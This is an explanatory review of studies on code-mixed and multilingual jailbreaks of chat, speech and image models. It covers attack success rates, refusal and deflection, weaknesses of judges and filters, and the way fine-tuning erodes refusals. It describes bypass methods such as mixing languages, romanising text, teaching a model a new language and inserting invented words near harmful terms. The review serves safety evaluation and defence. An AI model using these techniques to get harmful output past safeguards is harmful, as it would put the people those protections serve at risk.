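When Zhou's team mixed English with Chinese or Spanish, the models seem to have understood most of the requests they did not refuse. Results in Yoruba and Amharic are harder to interpret, since a model may leave a harmful request unanswered only because it did not understand it. Two projects from 2026 therefore count misunderstanding as a third outcome, alongside refusal and unsafe compliance. TukaBench mixes English with six African languages, and a volunteer team in the Cohere Labs community mixed English with Hindi and Romanian.

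A model can also appear safe because it lacks skill. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a model reproduced English song lyrics on request but no Yoruba ones. It could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics, so the Yoruba test measured its ability rather than its safety.

### The requests in TukaBench

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from 343 harmful requests that people in Nigeria wrote in English, many about local problems such as mobile-money fraud and mob violence. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the requests into Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Kiswahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa, and replaced places and institutions with ones familiar to speakers of each language.

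To mix the requests with English, the team gave a language model three sample sentences per language to imitate. One bilingual speaker per language then rewrote whatever sounded unnatural. A harmless request in this style would be:

> Mo fẹ́ book ticket lọ sí Ibadan lọ́la.

It means "I want to book a ticket to Ibadan tomorrow." Yoruba is the matrix language, and "book" and "ticket" are English. The team had no time to check mixed sentences in isiXhosa and says it left the language out, but one of its results tables includes isiXhosa. The figures below for mixed requests cover the other six languages.

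The team ran the English drafts through GPT-5.2 and dropped those it trivially refused, so attack success rates are probably higher than they would be for an unfiltered set. The filter also puts GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage in comparisons with other models, because the requests GPT-5.2 handled best are missing. It's unclear how strict the filter was, since GPT-5.2 still refused 83% of the English versions in the final test. The filter matters less for comparing the mixed requests with the African-language ones, because both come from the same drafts.

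The benchmark also contains 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, an English test set, in a faithful translation and in a version adapted to African settings. Adapting the requests but keeping them in English raised GPT-4o's attack success rate from 3% to 23%, while translating the original requests raised it to an average of only 15% across the seven African languages. However, the adapted requests contain more detail than the originals, so the local setting may not be the only cause of the increase.

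### Success among the requests a model understood

GPT-4.1 served as the model judge and labelled each response as jailbroken, refused or deflected. Akinode and colleagues introduced the third label to capture misunderstandings, and it shows how misleading an attack success rate can be on its own. Over all 543 harmful requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 39.9% in English and 38.1% on average in six African languages, so the model looks about equally safe in both. But it deflected 3.8% of the requests in English and 44.1% in the African languages. If we leave out the deflected requests, the share of harmful responses is

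harmful ÷ (harmful + refused)

English: 39.9 ÷ (39.9 + 56.3) = 41%

African languages: 38.1 ÷ (38.1 + 17.8) = 68%

GPT-3.5 Turbo was therefore much less safe in the African languages among the requests it apparently understood. The same calculation gives a similar rise for Claude Haiku 4.5, small rises for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a slight fall for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Model | Attack success: English / African | Deflected: English / African | Success without deflected requests: English / African |
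|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9 / 38.1% | 3.8 / 44.1% | 41 / 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 / 9.3% | 3.5 / 7.6% | 6 / 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 / 2.4% | 21.9 / 44.0% | 3 / 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 / 32.6% | 5.0 / 24.0% | 15 / 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 / 7.5% | 8.4 / 12.6% | 12 / 9% |

Dividing harmful answers by understood requests creates a selection problem, because the requests that a model understands in Yoruba are not the same ones that it understands in English. Suppose 50 of 100 requests use common words and 50 use rare ones. When a model understands all 100, it gives harmful answers to 30 of the requests with common words and 10 of those with rare words, so its rate is 40%. In another language it understands only the requests with common words and again gives harmful answers to 30 of them. Its rate among understood requests is now 30 ÷ 50 = 60%, although its willingness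 to answer each request hasn't changed. This could explain some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's rise from 41% to 68%. If it had understood every request in the African languages, and responded as it did to the ones it actually understood, its attack success rate could have been anywhere from 38% to 82%.

Not every deflection is a misunderstanding, either. The judge's instructions define a deflected response as "irrelevant, incomplete, or evasive", which also covers a tactful change of subject or an unfinished answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English requests, and it is very unlikely to have misunderstood that many.

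Conversely, a model can refuse a request it has not understood, perhaps because of one alarming word. The harmless requests in the benchmark suggest that this happens. JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, so a model should find the two about equally easy to read. The eight models with results for both sets deflected, on average, 13% of the harmless requests in English and 28% in the six African languages. For the harmful requests, deflections rose only from 2% to 9%. This rise was probably smaller in part because the models refused some harmful requests without fully understanding them.

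This comparison is rough because the labels for harmless requests look unreliable. According to those labels, the eight models refused 48% of the harmless requests in English, which is very high for requests such as a guide to getting an edge in online exams. The only judge instructions in the paper describe the user's prompt as harmful. If the judge was also given these instructions for the harmless set, they may have influenced the labels.

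### English mixed with six African languages

The next table shows averages over six languages for the 343 requests written for African settings. Akinode and colleagues publish the mixed rates and their differences from the African-language rates, and the other figures follow from these. A dash means they give no separate English rate for these requests.

| Model | Attack success: English / African / mixed | Deflected: African / mixed | Refused: African / mixed |
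|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – / 26.2 / 26.5% | 57.5 / 47.3% | 16.3 / 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.6 / 25.9 / 24.2% | 21.6 / 13.0% | 52.5 / 62.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3 / 12.8 / 10.4% | 12.1 / 7.0% | 75.1 / 82.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | – / 11.6 / 10.0% | 24.4 / 13.5% | 64.0 / 76.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 23.6 / 17.2 / 16.5% | 13.2 / 8.2% | 69.6 / 75.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 / 28.9 / 21.6% | 29.1 / 13.9% | 42.0 / 64.5% |
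| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.8 / 12.0 / 11.4% | 16.7 / 13.7% | 71.3 / 74.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.3 / 22.2 / 18.8% | 25.6 / 15.4% | 52.2 / 65.8% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 22.2 / 18.5 / 19.2% | 26.2 / 17.1% | 55.3 / 63.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | – / 23.4 / 21.7% | 19.7 / 15.1% | 56.9 / 63.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | – / 19.1 / 18.1% | 17.3 / 7.7% | 63.6 / 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – / 13.6 / 14.3% | 12.6 / 36.9% | 73.8 / 48.8% |
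| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – / 2.7 / 26.8% | 59.9 / 9.0% | 37.4 / 64.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | – / 8.4 / 4.8% | 20.0 / 40.9% | 71.6 / 54.3% |

Mixing in English lowered attack success for ten of the 14 models and raised it by less than 1 percentage point for three of the other four. The English words seem to have helped most models understand the requests, and better understanding mostly led to refusals. In Amharic, for example, GPT-5.2 deflected 31% of the unmixed requests and 15% of the mixed ones. Its attack success rate also fell, from 12% to 8%, so its refusal rate rose by nearly 20 points.

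The mixed requests were no more effective than English ones either. For the seven models with an English attack success rate, the average was 20.6% in English, 19.6% in the African languages and 17.4% in mixed text. Only GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses to mixed requests more often than to English ones, each by about 1 percentage point.

These results differ sharply from those for romanised Hindi, where Aswal and Jaiswal found that mixing raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 6% to 34%. Most of the models in TukaBench are larger and newer, which may explain part of the difference. The English requests in TukaBench are also harder to recognise as harmful, so the models already answered many of them, which left less room for mixing to raise the success rate.

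Gemini 3.1 Pro is the main exception. Its attack success rate rose by 24.1 points and its deflections fell by 50.9. Akinode and colleagues' general explanation is that English words help a model engage with a request, which it may then refuse or comply with. This doesn't account for Gemini's 26.8% attack success rate on mixed prompts, because the model should understand English best, yet it gave harmful responses to only 2.1% of the full set of requests in English. Either mixing causes a failure in this model that neither language causes alone, or something else changed between the two runs.

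Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5 both deflected mixed requests more often than African-language ones, by over 20 percentage points, which contradicts the paper's statement that code-switching "reliably reduces off-target generation". Deflections rose by 19 to 41 points in five languages, but in Kiswahili they rose by only 3 points for Gemini and fell by 5.5 for Qwen. Answers that break off count as deflected, but a difference in length limits is unlikely to be the cause, because Akinode and colleagues report the same settings for mixed and unmixed requests. They also gave reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro a limit of 2,000 tokens so that their answers would not be cut off. The reason for the rise is unclear.

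Gemma 4's attack success rate on mixed Kiswahili requests is oddly low, at 0% compared with 19% to 26% in the other five languages. Mixing lowers the model's average attack success rate by 1 point, but would raise it by 2.7 points if Kiswahili were excluded.

Finally, the team code-mixed only harmful requests. Testing harmless code-mixed requests too would show whether refusal rates are higher because the models recognize harm better or because they tend to refuse code-mixed text in general.

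### What native speakers found in the responses

All these rates depend on GPT-4.1's labels. To check those labels, Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers of each language label five models' responses to the same 50 requests, 1,500 responses in all, and used the majority label. They excluded the 85 responses on which all three speakers disagreed, 36 of which were in Amharic. The table shows how often each model judge agreed with the majority label.

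| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |
| All six | 65.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% |

Agreement between the judges and people is far lower than in the human audit of English, Chinese and Spanish mixtures, where they matched on at least 95% of responses. The newer judges do only slightly better than GPT-4.1. Agreement is lower for Amharic than for Igbo or Yoruba, even though Amharic has more training text. Akinode and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to Amharic's script.

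Where GPT-4.1 and the native speakers disagree, GPT-4.1 may well be missing harmful responses. The native speakers labelled 33% of the responses as jailbroken and 35% as refused. For the same five models on all the African-language requests, GPT-4.1 labelled an average of 18% as jailbroken and 66% as refused. For GPT-5.2, the native speakers labelled 26% as jailbroken and GPT-4.1 labelled 9%. The 50 requests may have been harder than average, but even on the 343 locally written requests, GPT-4.1 labelled only about 13% of GPT-5.2's responses as jailbroken.

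If GPT-4.1 misses this much harm in African languages, the attack success rates above are too low. The implications for the effect of mixing are less clear, because the native speakers labelled no responses to mixed requests. GPT-4.1 might judge those responses more accurately if they contain more English. It would then have missed more harm in the unmixed condition, and mixing would have lowered attack success by more than the table suggests.

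### Tiny Aya with Hindi and Romanian

Tiny Aya Global is a small open model with 3.35 billion parameters that Cohere trained on more than 70 languages. Cohere intends people to adapt it for their own communities, where many people mix languages every day. In *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, the Cohere Labs team tested the model with harmful requests that mix English with Hindi or Romanian.

The team built its requests from recent news so that they could not have been in the model's training data, as an old public test set might have been. The news covered seven kinds of harm: cybercrime, fraud using AI, manipulation of information, abuse of privacy, violent conflict, violent crime and hate speech. A program generated the mixed requests, and native or near-native speakers checked them. Versions with Chinese and Indonesian were still in progress.

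At first the team sorted responses into harmful and not harmful, but many fitted neither label well because the model had answered in the wrong language, treated the request as a translation exercise, or written something incoherent. The team therefore added a third label, "confused", to the instructions for its model judge. The original model would have counted as 96% safe under the two-label scheme, but it refused 66% of the requests and was confused by about 30%. The remaining responses, about 4%, were harmful.

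If the model had understood the 30 requests in every 100 that confused it, its rate of harmful responses could be anywhere from 4%, if it refused them all, to 34% (4 + 30), if it answered them all. If it treated them like the requests it did understand, the rate would be 4 ÷ (4 + 66), or about 6%, but that estimate has the same selection problem as the calculation for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that scores 96% safe could therefore be very safe, or it could answer as many as a third of harmful requests. Even this range assumes that the model understood everything it refused.

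The TukaBench results suggest how such requests might turn out. For most models, adding English words turned deflections into refusals. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, about half of the deflections became refusals and half became harmful answers, if the two runs are comparable. Newer versions of a model can also bring mixed results. On the unmixed Amharic requests, deflections fell from 50% with Grok 3 to 27% with Grok 4.3, but harmful responses rose from 13% to 18%. Grok 4.3 also refused far more often, so most of the requests it could handle led to refusals.

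The Tiny Aya figures are preliminary. They come from a project post that gives no sample sizes and no separate results for Romanian, so we can't tell whether the model handles Romanian-English requests better or worse than Hindi-English ones. Cohere's July overview, *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026), describes the project but adds no figures, and the team doesn't seem to have published a paper or data set since.

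The post also lacks a comparison with unmixed requests. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, tested the same model on 291 MultiJail requests in four languages. They classified its responses with a guard, a model that labels each response as safe or unsafe and, separately, as a refusal or not.

| Language | Refused | Flagged as unsafe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.1% | 6.9% | at least 22% |
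| Chinese | 66.3% | 8.6% | at least 25% |
| Korean | 59.8% | 5.2% | at least 35% |
| Swahili | 50.9% | 6.2% | at least 43% |

Tiny Aya refused mixed requests about as often as ordinary Chinese ones. Even in English, a large share of its responses are evidently neither refusals nor unsafe. Many of these may be harmless advice, which the Cohere Labs team would presumably not label as confused, so the last column is not a confusion rate. Without unmixed requests from the same news stories, there is no way to tell how much of the 30% comes from mixing languages.

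### When a model answers in the wrong language

Part of what the team calls confusion has a name of its own. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, define language confusion as a failure to write in the language the user wants. A model may answer an Arabic question entirely in English, switch for some lines, or drop in a stray English word. They treat this as an error, unlike the natural code-switching of bilingual people. Their main measure is

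line-level pass rate = responses with every line in the right language ÷ all responses

With prompts in a single language, Llama 3 70B had an average pass rate of 46%, and in Korean it was 0%. Its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, had a rate of 99%, about the same as GPT-4o's. Llama 3 mostly failed by answering in English, which doesn't show that it misunderstood the question, because a model can understand a Korean request and refuse it in English.

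For mixed requests, it isn't clear which language the reply should be in. A Hindi-English speaker may be equally happy with Hindi, English or both. Das and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models answered more than 98% of romanised mixed prompts in English. If a judge treats such answers as confused, it will overcount misunderstandings and may leave refusals out of the refusal rate. The Cohere Labs post lists answers in the wrong language among the signs of confusion but doesn't explain how the judge handled replies in one of the request's two languages. Labelling a response's language separately from its content would avoid the problem.

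The team suspects that language confusion and the loss of refusals have a common cause. It cites *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025), which it says traced the confusion to particular neurons in a model's last layers. The team hypothesizes that the refusal direction works reliably only when the model's activations resemble those for English, and that mixed text may produce activations that don't. The evidence so far comes from one prompt. The model handled a Hindi-English mixture in Latin letters fairly smoothly, but its attention patterns broke down when the team added a Chinese character. The team says the idea needs testing on more prompts and models.

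### Fine-tuning on harmful and harmless examples

Because anyone can fine-tune an open model, the Cohere Labs team also trained Tiny Aya on harmful examples and then tested it with mixed requests. The team used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Harmful responses increased after as few as 50 examples. The harm rate rose sharply when the added weights had a strong influence on the model, but stayed much lower when their influence was weak. A single fine-tuning run is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could undo a model's safety training.

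Across the models the team fine-tuned in English, 44% to 45% of responses were confused, compared with about 30% for the original model. Fine-tuning may have damaged the model's understanding of code-mixed text as well as its safety, in which case the harm rate would understate how much fine-tuning had weakened refusal. With 45% of responses confused, the harm rate could fall anywhere in a 45-point range if the model had understood every request. The post doesn't give the harm rates in its text or report a control in which the team fine-tuned the model on the same number of harmless examples.

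Such a control matters because harmless training can also weaken safety. Nikkumbh and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya on 1,800 ordinary instructions and answers in English, Korean and Chinese. The guard then flagged 17.9% of responses to harmful Korean requests, up from 5.2%, with no clear change in English. The Korean rate rose by about as much when they left Korean out of the training data. Refusals fell by 5 to 10 points in all four languages they tested, including Swahili, which was never in the training data.

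The guard overestimated the change. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who did not know which model had written each response, each found a rise only about 40% to 75% as large as the guard's. The guard also flagged responses to harmless Korean requests 5.5 percentage points more often after fine-tuning. This may be partly due to a change in the model's style, although the model may also have answered more requests that only sound dangerous. The confused responses in the mixed-language project raise a similar problem, because training a model may change how a judge rates its responses even when they are equally harmful.

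*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the effect of harmless training on safety varies with the training language and is more drastic in small models than in large ones. Tiny Aya's results after harmful or harmless training may therefore be weak evidence about larger models.

### Teaching a model a new language

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *Tongue-Tied*, tested how a model responds to harmful requests in a language it has only just learned. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on harmless instructions in Newari, a language of Nepal with little text online, and in two invented languages. One was Newari with each word spelled backwards, and the other was English with each letter replaced by a Devanagari one. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench in English and in its new language. GPT-4o judged the responses after they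 were translated back into English.

| Training data | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in the new language |
|---|---|---|
| Newari | 32 | 44 |
| Reversed Newari | 28 | 65 |
| English in Devanagari letters | 32 | 59 |
| Newari and translations to and from English | 44 | 49 |
| Reversed Newari and translations to and from English | 42 | 67 |

The models were less safe in the new language in every case, though the difference of 5 requests in the fourth row could easily be chance. GPT-4o mini, which the researchers trained on only 4,000 examples, gave unsafe responses to 7 requests in English and 31 in the new language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to write in a new language from examples in the prompt alone and gave 57 unsafe responses in it. The results table lists 100 unsafe responses for Claude in English, but the text reports a rate of 0%, so the table probably swaps the unsafe and safe entries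 in that row.

Adding translations to the training data raised the number of unsafe responses in English by 12 and 14 but made little difference in the new languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan conclude that a model's safety training in English deteriorates when it learns another language. But the table has no results for Llama 3 before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how many of the 28 to 44 unsafe responses in English were due to fine-tuning.

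They also estimated how strongly the model favoured English tokens at each layer as it wrote its response. In the last layers, English had higher probabilities for safe responses than for unsafe ones. They take this as a sign that safety depends on English. But if the model had learned its refusals in English and tended to write them in English, they would show this preference whatever caused the refusal. The models trained with translations also favoured English more strongly than the others, yet gave more unsafe responses.

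*Tongue-Tied* used requests written entirely in one language, so it is only indirect evidence about code-mixing. It is still relevant to the 30% of mixed requests that confused Tiny Aya. Llama 3 could not recognise the new languages before training. After learning them from harmless text, it answered roughly half of the harmful requests instead of refusing them. A developer who improves a model's understanding of mixed Hindi or Romanian with ordinary text alone could get a similar result, although the English in such text might help the model refuse, as it did for most models in TukaBench.

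## Filters, spoken requests and other defences

A developer can defend against harmful code-mixed requests with filters, safety training and instructions. A filter is a separate program that checks the request before it reaches the model, or the response before it reaches the user, and blocks anything it classifies as unsafe. Safety training changes the model itself. Instructions, usually placed before the user's message, specify how the model should handle unclear or suspicious requests. All three defences can also block or refuse harmless requests, an error called over-refusal. Much of this over-refusal would affect people who mix languages every day.

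### Filters on mixed requests

Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, ran four open filters on the MultiJail requests and on the ten-language mixtures that Yoo and colleagues had made from them. They scored each filter by F1, which counts both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

MultiJail contains only harmful requests, so false alarms are impossible, and each F1 score corresponds to a whole number of missed requests out of 315.

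| Filter | F1: English / mixed | Missed requests: English / mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 94.5 / 86.3% | 33 / 76 |
| MD-Judge | 92.3 / 49.6% | 45 / 211 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.3 / 62.8% | 125 / 171 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.2 / 75.3% | 104 / 125 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that code-switching significantly weakens the filters, which is true in comparison with English. But Aegis-Defensive and MD-Judge did worse on requests translated entirely into other languages than on the mixtures, and the two versions of Llama Guard did about the same on both. Mixing ten languages therefore added little to the effect of switching from English to another language. Yoo and colleagues found much the same for chat models with Javanese.

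The same team built a more realistic set by having GPT-3.5 Turbo replace some words in English requests with words from one other language, but they show the results only in charts. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for eleven filters, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Google, on part of this set. On average, F1 was about 4 points lower for mixed requests than for English ones, and about 11 points lower for fully translated requests. Mixing lowered F1 by only half a point for Llama Guard 3, but by 10 points for DuoGuard, a small filter. Ten of the eleven filters did better on mixed requests than on full translations, probably because the mixed requests kept English grammar and most of the English words.

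Some newer filters score well even on the ten-language mixtures. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025), who work for the security company Repello AI, report an F1 of 93% for the smaller version of their filter, compared with 77% for Llama Guard 3 and 53% for DuoGuard. The comparison favours filters that flag a lot, because the ten-language set contains no harmless requests. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests, the two versions of CREST scored only 67% and 70%.

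### Bangla in two scripts

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of mixing languages from that of romanised text. It used three versions of each of 2,049 test prompts: one in Bangla script; one in Bangla script with about 40% of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones; and one entirely in romanised Bangla. Programs produced the second and third versions, and nobody checked them.

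The next table gives the share of the 1,351 unsafe prompts that each filter passed as safe. It also gives the share of the 1,037 prompts asking for harmful help that got a harmful answer with that filter in place, averaged over six chat models. In the second row, each chat model classified the prompts itself.

| Filter | Passed as safe: Bangla / mixed / romanised | Harmful answers: Bangla / mixed / romanised |
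|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.8 / 36.6 / 34.0% |
| The chat model itself | 47.0 / 49.1 / 63.4% | 30.2 / 30.5 / 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 / 60.1 / 51.8% | 27.5 / 27.8 / 19.3% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 / 35.2 / 60.4% | 19.6 / 19.2 / 22.5% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 / 32.3 / 62.9% | 16.5 / 16.6 / 22.6% |

Mixing changed the filters' results by only 2 or 3 points. Romanisation was a much bigger problem for PolyGuard and IndicGuard, which passed about twice as many unsafe prompts when they were written in Latin letters. OpenAI's moderation filter also missed most of Aswal and Jaiswal's respelled Hindi-English requests. Kabir and colleagues did not test Bangla that is both romanised and mixed with English, although many people write this way.

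Some of the prompts that the filters let through may not have needed blocking, because Kabir and colleagues took their labels from the categories of older data sets instead of judging each prompt. For example, every prompt in one data set's mental-health category counts as harmful, although it may be right to let a question about mental health reach the model. The "unsafe" label also covers 314 insulting prompts that don't ask for harmful help and that should get a useful answer under the study's own rules. PolyGuard and IndicGuard blocked up to 63% of them. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports no over-refusal on XSTest, so a perfect score on that test does not rule out this kind of over-blocking.

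Kabir and colleagues also trained their own filter, and the results are some of the most direct evidence on whether mixed training data helps. The scores below are F1 averages over four severity levels.

| Training text | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on mixed text | Tested on romanised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2% | 76.3% | 39.4% |
| Mixed | 81.2% | 85.9% | 42.9% |
| Romanised | 44.7% | 34.6% | 80.2% |
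| All three | 87.8% | 88.3% | 84.4% |

Training on mixed text instead of Bangla script improved the score on mixed text by almost 10 points but barely helped with romanised text. The filter trained on all three kinds of text passed no more than 1% of unsafe prompts as safe in any of them. It would probably do worse elsewhere, because the training and test prompts came from the same data sets. Also, 576 of the 698 safe test prompts are product complaints that a program had put into customer-service templates. A filter can recognise those without learning anything about safety, so it could raise false alarms much more often on ordinary questions.

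### Real mixed prompts and their translations

Programs produced the mixed text in all of these filter tests, whereas people wrote it in *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026). Students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states tried to get harmful pictures out of image generators, and they could write in any language. The collection contains over 26,000 pairs of a prompt and an image that a participant considered harmful. In one harmless-looking prompt, a participant asked for a picture of some *dabbobi*, Hausa for "animals", on a ranch in the Nigerian state of Kano.

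Rastogi and colleagues tested whether mixing languages hides harmful content from filters. They ran two filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API, on the mixed prompts, then translated the non-English words into English with Google Translate and ran the filters again. The percentages below are shares of all the prompts tested.

| Filter's verdict | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
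| Safe when mixed, unsafe in English | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Unsafe when mixed, safe in English | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |

ShieldGemma thus passed 2.13% of all prompts that it would have flagged in English. As a share of the prompts it flagged in English, that is much more:

ShieldGemma: 2.13 ÷ (2.13 + 3.33) = 39%

Perspective API: 5.27 ÷ (5.27 + 15.66) = 25%

Some code-mixed prompts evidently can get around safety filters, as Rastogi and colleagues conclude, but the filters were hardly more lenient on mixed prompts overall. ShieldGemma flagged 4.9% of the mixed prompts and 5.5% of the English ones, and Perspective API flagged 20.6% and 20.9%. Both were unreliable on mixed text. At least one filter passed a prompt about a man serving raw pork in a *masjid* but flagged it when the word was "mosque". Almost as many prompts changed in the other direction. For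 example, a prompt about a man holding *igiya*, the Hausa word for rope, was flagged until Google Translate turned it into English.

It's also unclear which of the filter's classifications were correct. "Unsafe" here means only that the filter flagged a machine translation of the prompt, and the organisers had encouraged participants to write innocent-sounding prompts that led to harmful pictures. A filter that checks only the text may be correct to pass such a prompt.

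Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, compared hateful and harmless content in English with the same content in mixed Tamil and English. The moderation system could allow a text, flag it or send it to a person for review. Its decision changed for 26.5% of the texts. When the language was mixed, the system flagged 10.4% of harmless texts, up from 6.9%, and sent 29.7% of all texts for review, up from 13.8%. The researchers had set its thresholds on English text, and different thresholds for mixed text might reduce the problem.

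### Translating before screening

A developer with a good English filter could translate every request into English and screen the translation. Results from *Going PLACES* suggest that this would make ShieldGemma newly flag 2.13% of the paper's prompts and stop flagging 1.57%. A more cautious developer could screen both versions and block a prompt if the filter flagged either. ShieldGemma would then block 7.0% of the prompts instead of 4.9%, and Perspective API 25.9% instead of 20.6%. Nobody labelled the text of these prompts independently, so it is unknown how many of the extra blocks would be mistakes.

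*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) argues that translation can change or lose the harmful intent of a request. An insult may become milder, or a slang term may be translated literally into something harmless. In Kara-Isitt and colleagues' test, translating social media posts changed up to 32% of the labels. Translation can also make harm easier to see. Models refused more of Yoo and colleagues' mixtures when a machine had done the translating than when people had. Romanised text is an added difficulty because a translator has to identify the language of each word before translating.

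Screening the response could avoid some of these problems. In Das and colleagues' tests, several open models answered romanised mixed prompts almost entirely in English, the language filters handle best. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, found that even a simple classifier could effectively detect unsafe responses, though they tested ten separate languages and no mixed prompts. An attacker could still ask for a mixed answer, as Song and colleagues did, and the filter would then have to process mixed text.

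### Spoken requests in five European languages

Voice assistants have to recognise words by sound before they can judge them, which gives mixed speech more ways to go wrong than mixed text. Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026), in *SpeechJBB*, took the 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in JailbreakBench and translated them into German, Spanish, French and Italian. GPT-4o then mixed the languages in pairs, and a speech program read the results aloud. A harmless request in German and Italian might be:

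> Kannst du mir una ricetta für eine Suppe ohne cipolle geben?

It means "Can you give me a recipe for a soup without onions?" German supplies the grammar, and *una ricetta* and *cipolle* are Italian. A native or near-native speaker of all five languages checked the text and the audio. When English was one of the two languages in a pair, the other always supplied the grammar.

A model judge labelled each response as refused, deflected (off-topic) or jailbroken. The table separates requests in one language, mixtures that include English, and mixtures of two languages other than English.

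| Model | Refused: one language / with English / without English | Attack success: one language / with English / without English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1 / 96.9 / 90.6% | 2.7 / 2.6 / 7.9% |
| Gemma 3n | 95.0 / 93.3 / 81.5% | 4.6 / 3.8 / 14.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 94.6 / 91.3 / 80.3% | 5.2 / 7.3 / 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 / 90.0 / 79.0% | 6.8 / 7.8 / 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 89.4 / 84.8 / 71.8% | 8.8 / 10.8 / 15.7% |
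| Gemma 4 E4B | 75.0 / 66.8 / 58.0% | 24.2 / 29.8 / 33.0% |
| SALMoNN | 72.0 / 76.3 / 84.3% | 24.8 / 19.5 / 10.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 66.4 / 67.3 / 44.7% | 23.6 / 24.0 / 27.8% |
| Voxtral | 51.4 / 47.5 / 37.7% | 46.8 / 47.8 / 49.8% |
| Average | 81.5 / 79.3 / 69.8% | 16.4 / 17.0 / 20.9% |

Mixing with English raised attack success by only 0.6 points on average. Mixtures without English raised it by 4.5 points and lowered refusals by 12. Only six of the nine models follow the order in the last row, although Ceccatelli and colleagues describe it as consistent across models. For Gemini and Gemma 3n, requests mixed with English succeeded slightly less often than those in one language. SALMoNN follows the opposite order, probably because it understands little. In a separate test, it could hardly transcribe speech.

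The comparison is a little unfair to the mixtures without English, because one fifth of the one-language requests are in English, usually the safest language. We can correct for this with a worst-case assumption. If GPT-4o had given no harmful answers in English, its success rate in the other four languages would have to average

6.8 × 5 ÷ 4 = 8.5%

for its overall rate to be 6.8%. The rate for mixtures without English was 16.8%, so mixing adds at least 8 points for this model. The same calculation leaves an increase of at least 4 points for Gemini and 5 for Qwen3-Omni. For the average of all nine models, however, the increase could be as small as 0.4 points.

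These results suggest that the problem is not limited to low-resource languages. All five languages have plenty of training text, and GPT-4o refused 93% of the requests when each was in a single language. The Spanish results from Zhou's team, which used written prompts, support the same conclusion.

Mixing languages does reduce comprehension. On average, the models answered 71% of the harmless requests in one language but only 56% of those that mixed two languages other than English. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that poorer comprehension should make harmful answers rarer, so the rise in attack success must come from weaker safety. This argument works well for GPT-4o, which still answered 79% of the harmless requests in these mixtures. It is less conclusive for models that understood only part of a request. They could recognise the topic without recognising the harm, and the judge was told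 to count any on-topic and somewhat useful response as a successful attack if the model did not refuse.

Two people labelled 180 of the responses to check the judge. They often disagreed with it, and with each other, about whether a response was harmful or off-topic, but almost never confused a refusal with a harmful answer. The fall in refusals is therefore better established than the smaller rise in attack success.

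### Made-up words

Ceccatelli and colleagues then added invented words that sound like real ones, leaving every original word in place. A harmless example would be "Can you give me a brillop recipe for a soup without fandrel onions?" They concentrated the invented words around the harmful terms.

| Share of made-up words | Refused | Attack success: one language / with English / without English |
|---|---|---|
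| None | 76.2% | 16.4 / 17.0 / 20.9% |
| 10% | 72.1% | 18.1 / 19.9 / 22.3% |
| 30% | 65.6% | 21.6 / 21.3 / 24.0% |
| 50% | 63.4% | 23.6 / 24.8 / 25.5% |

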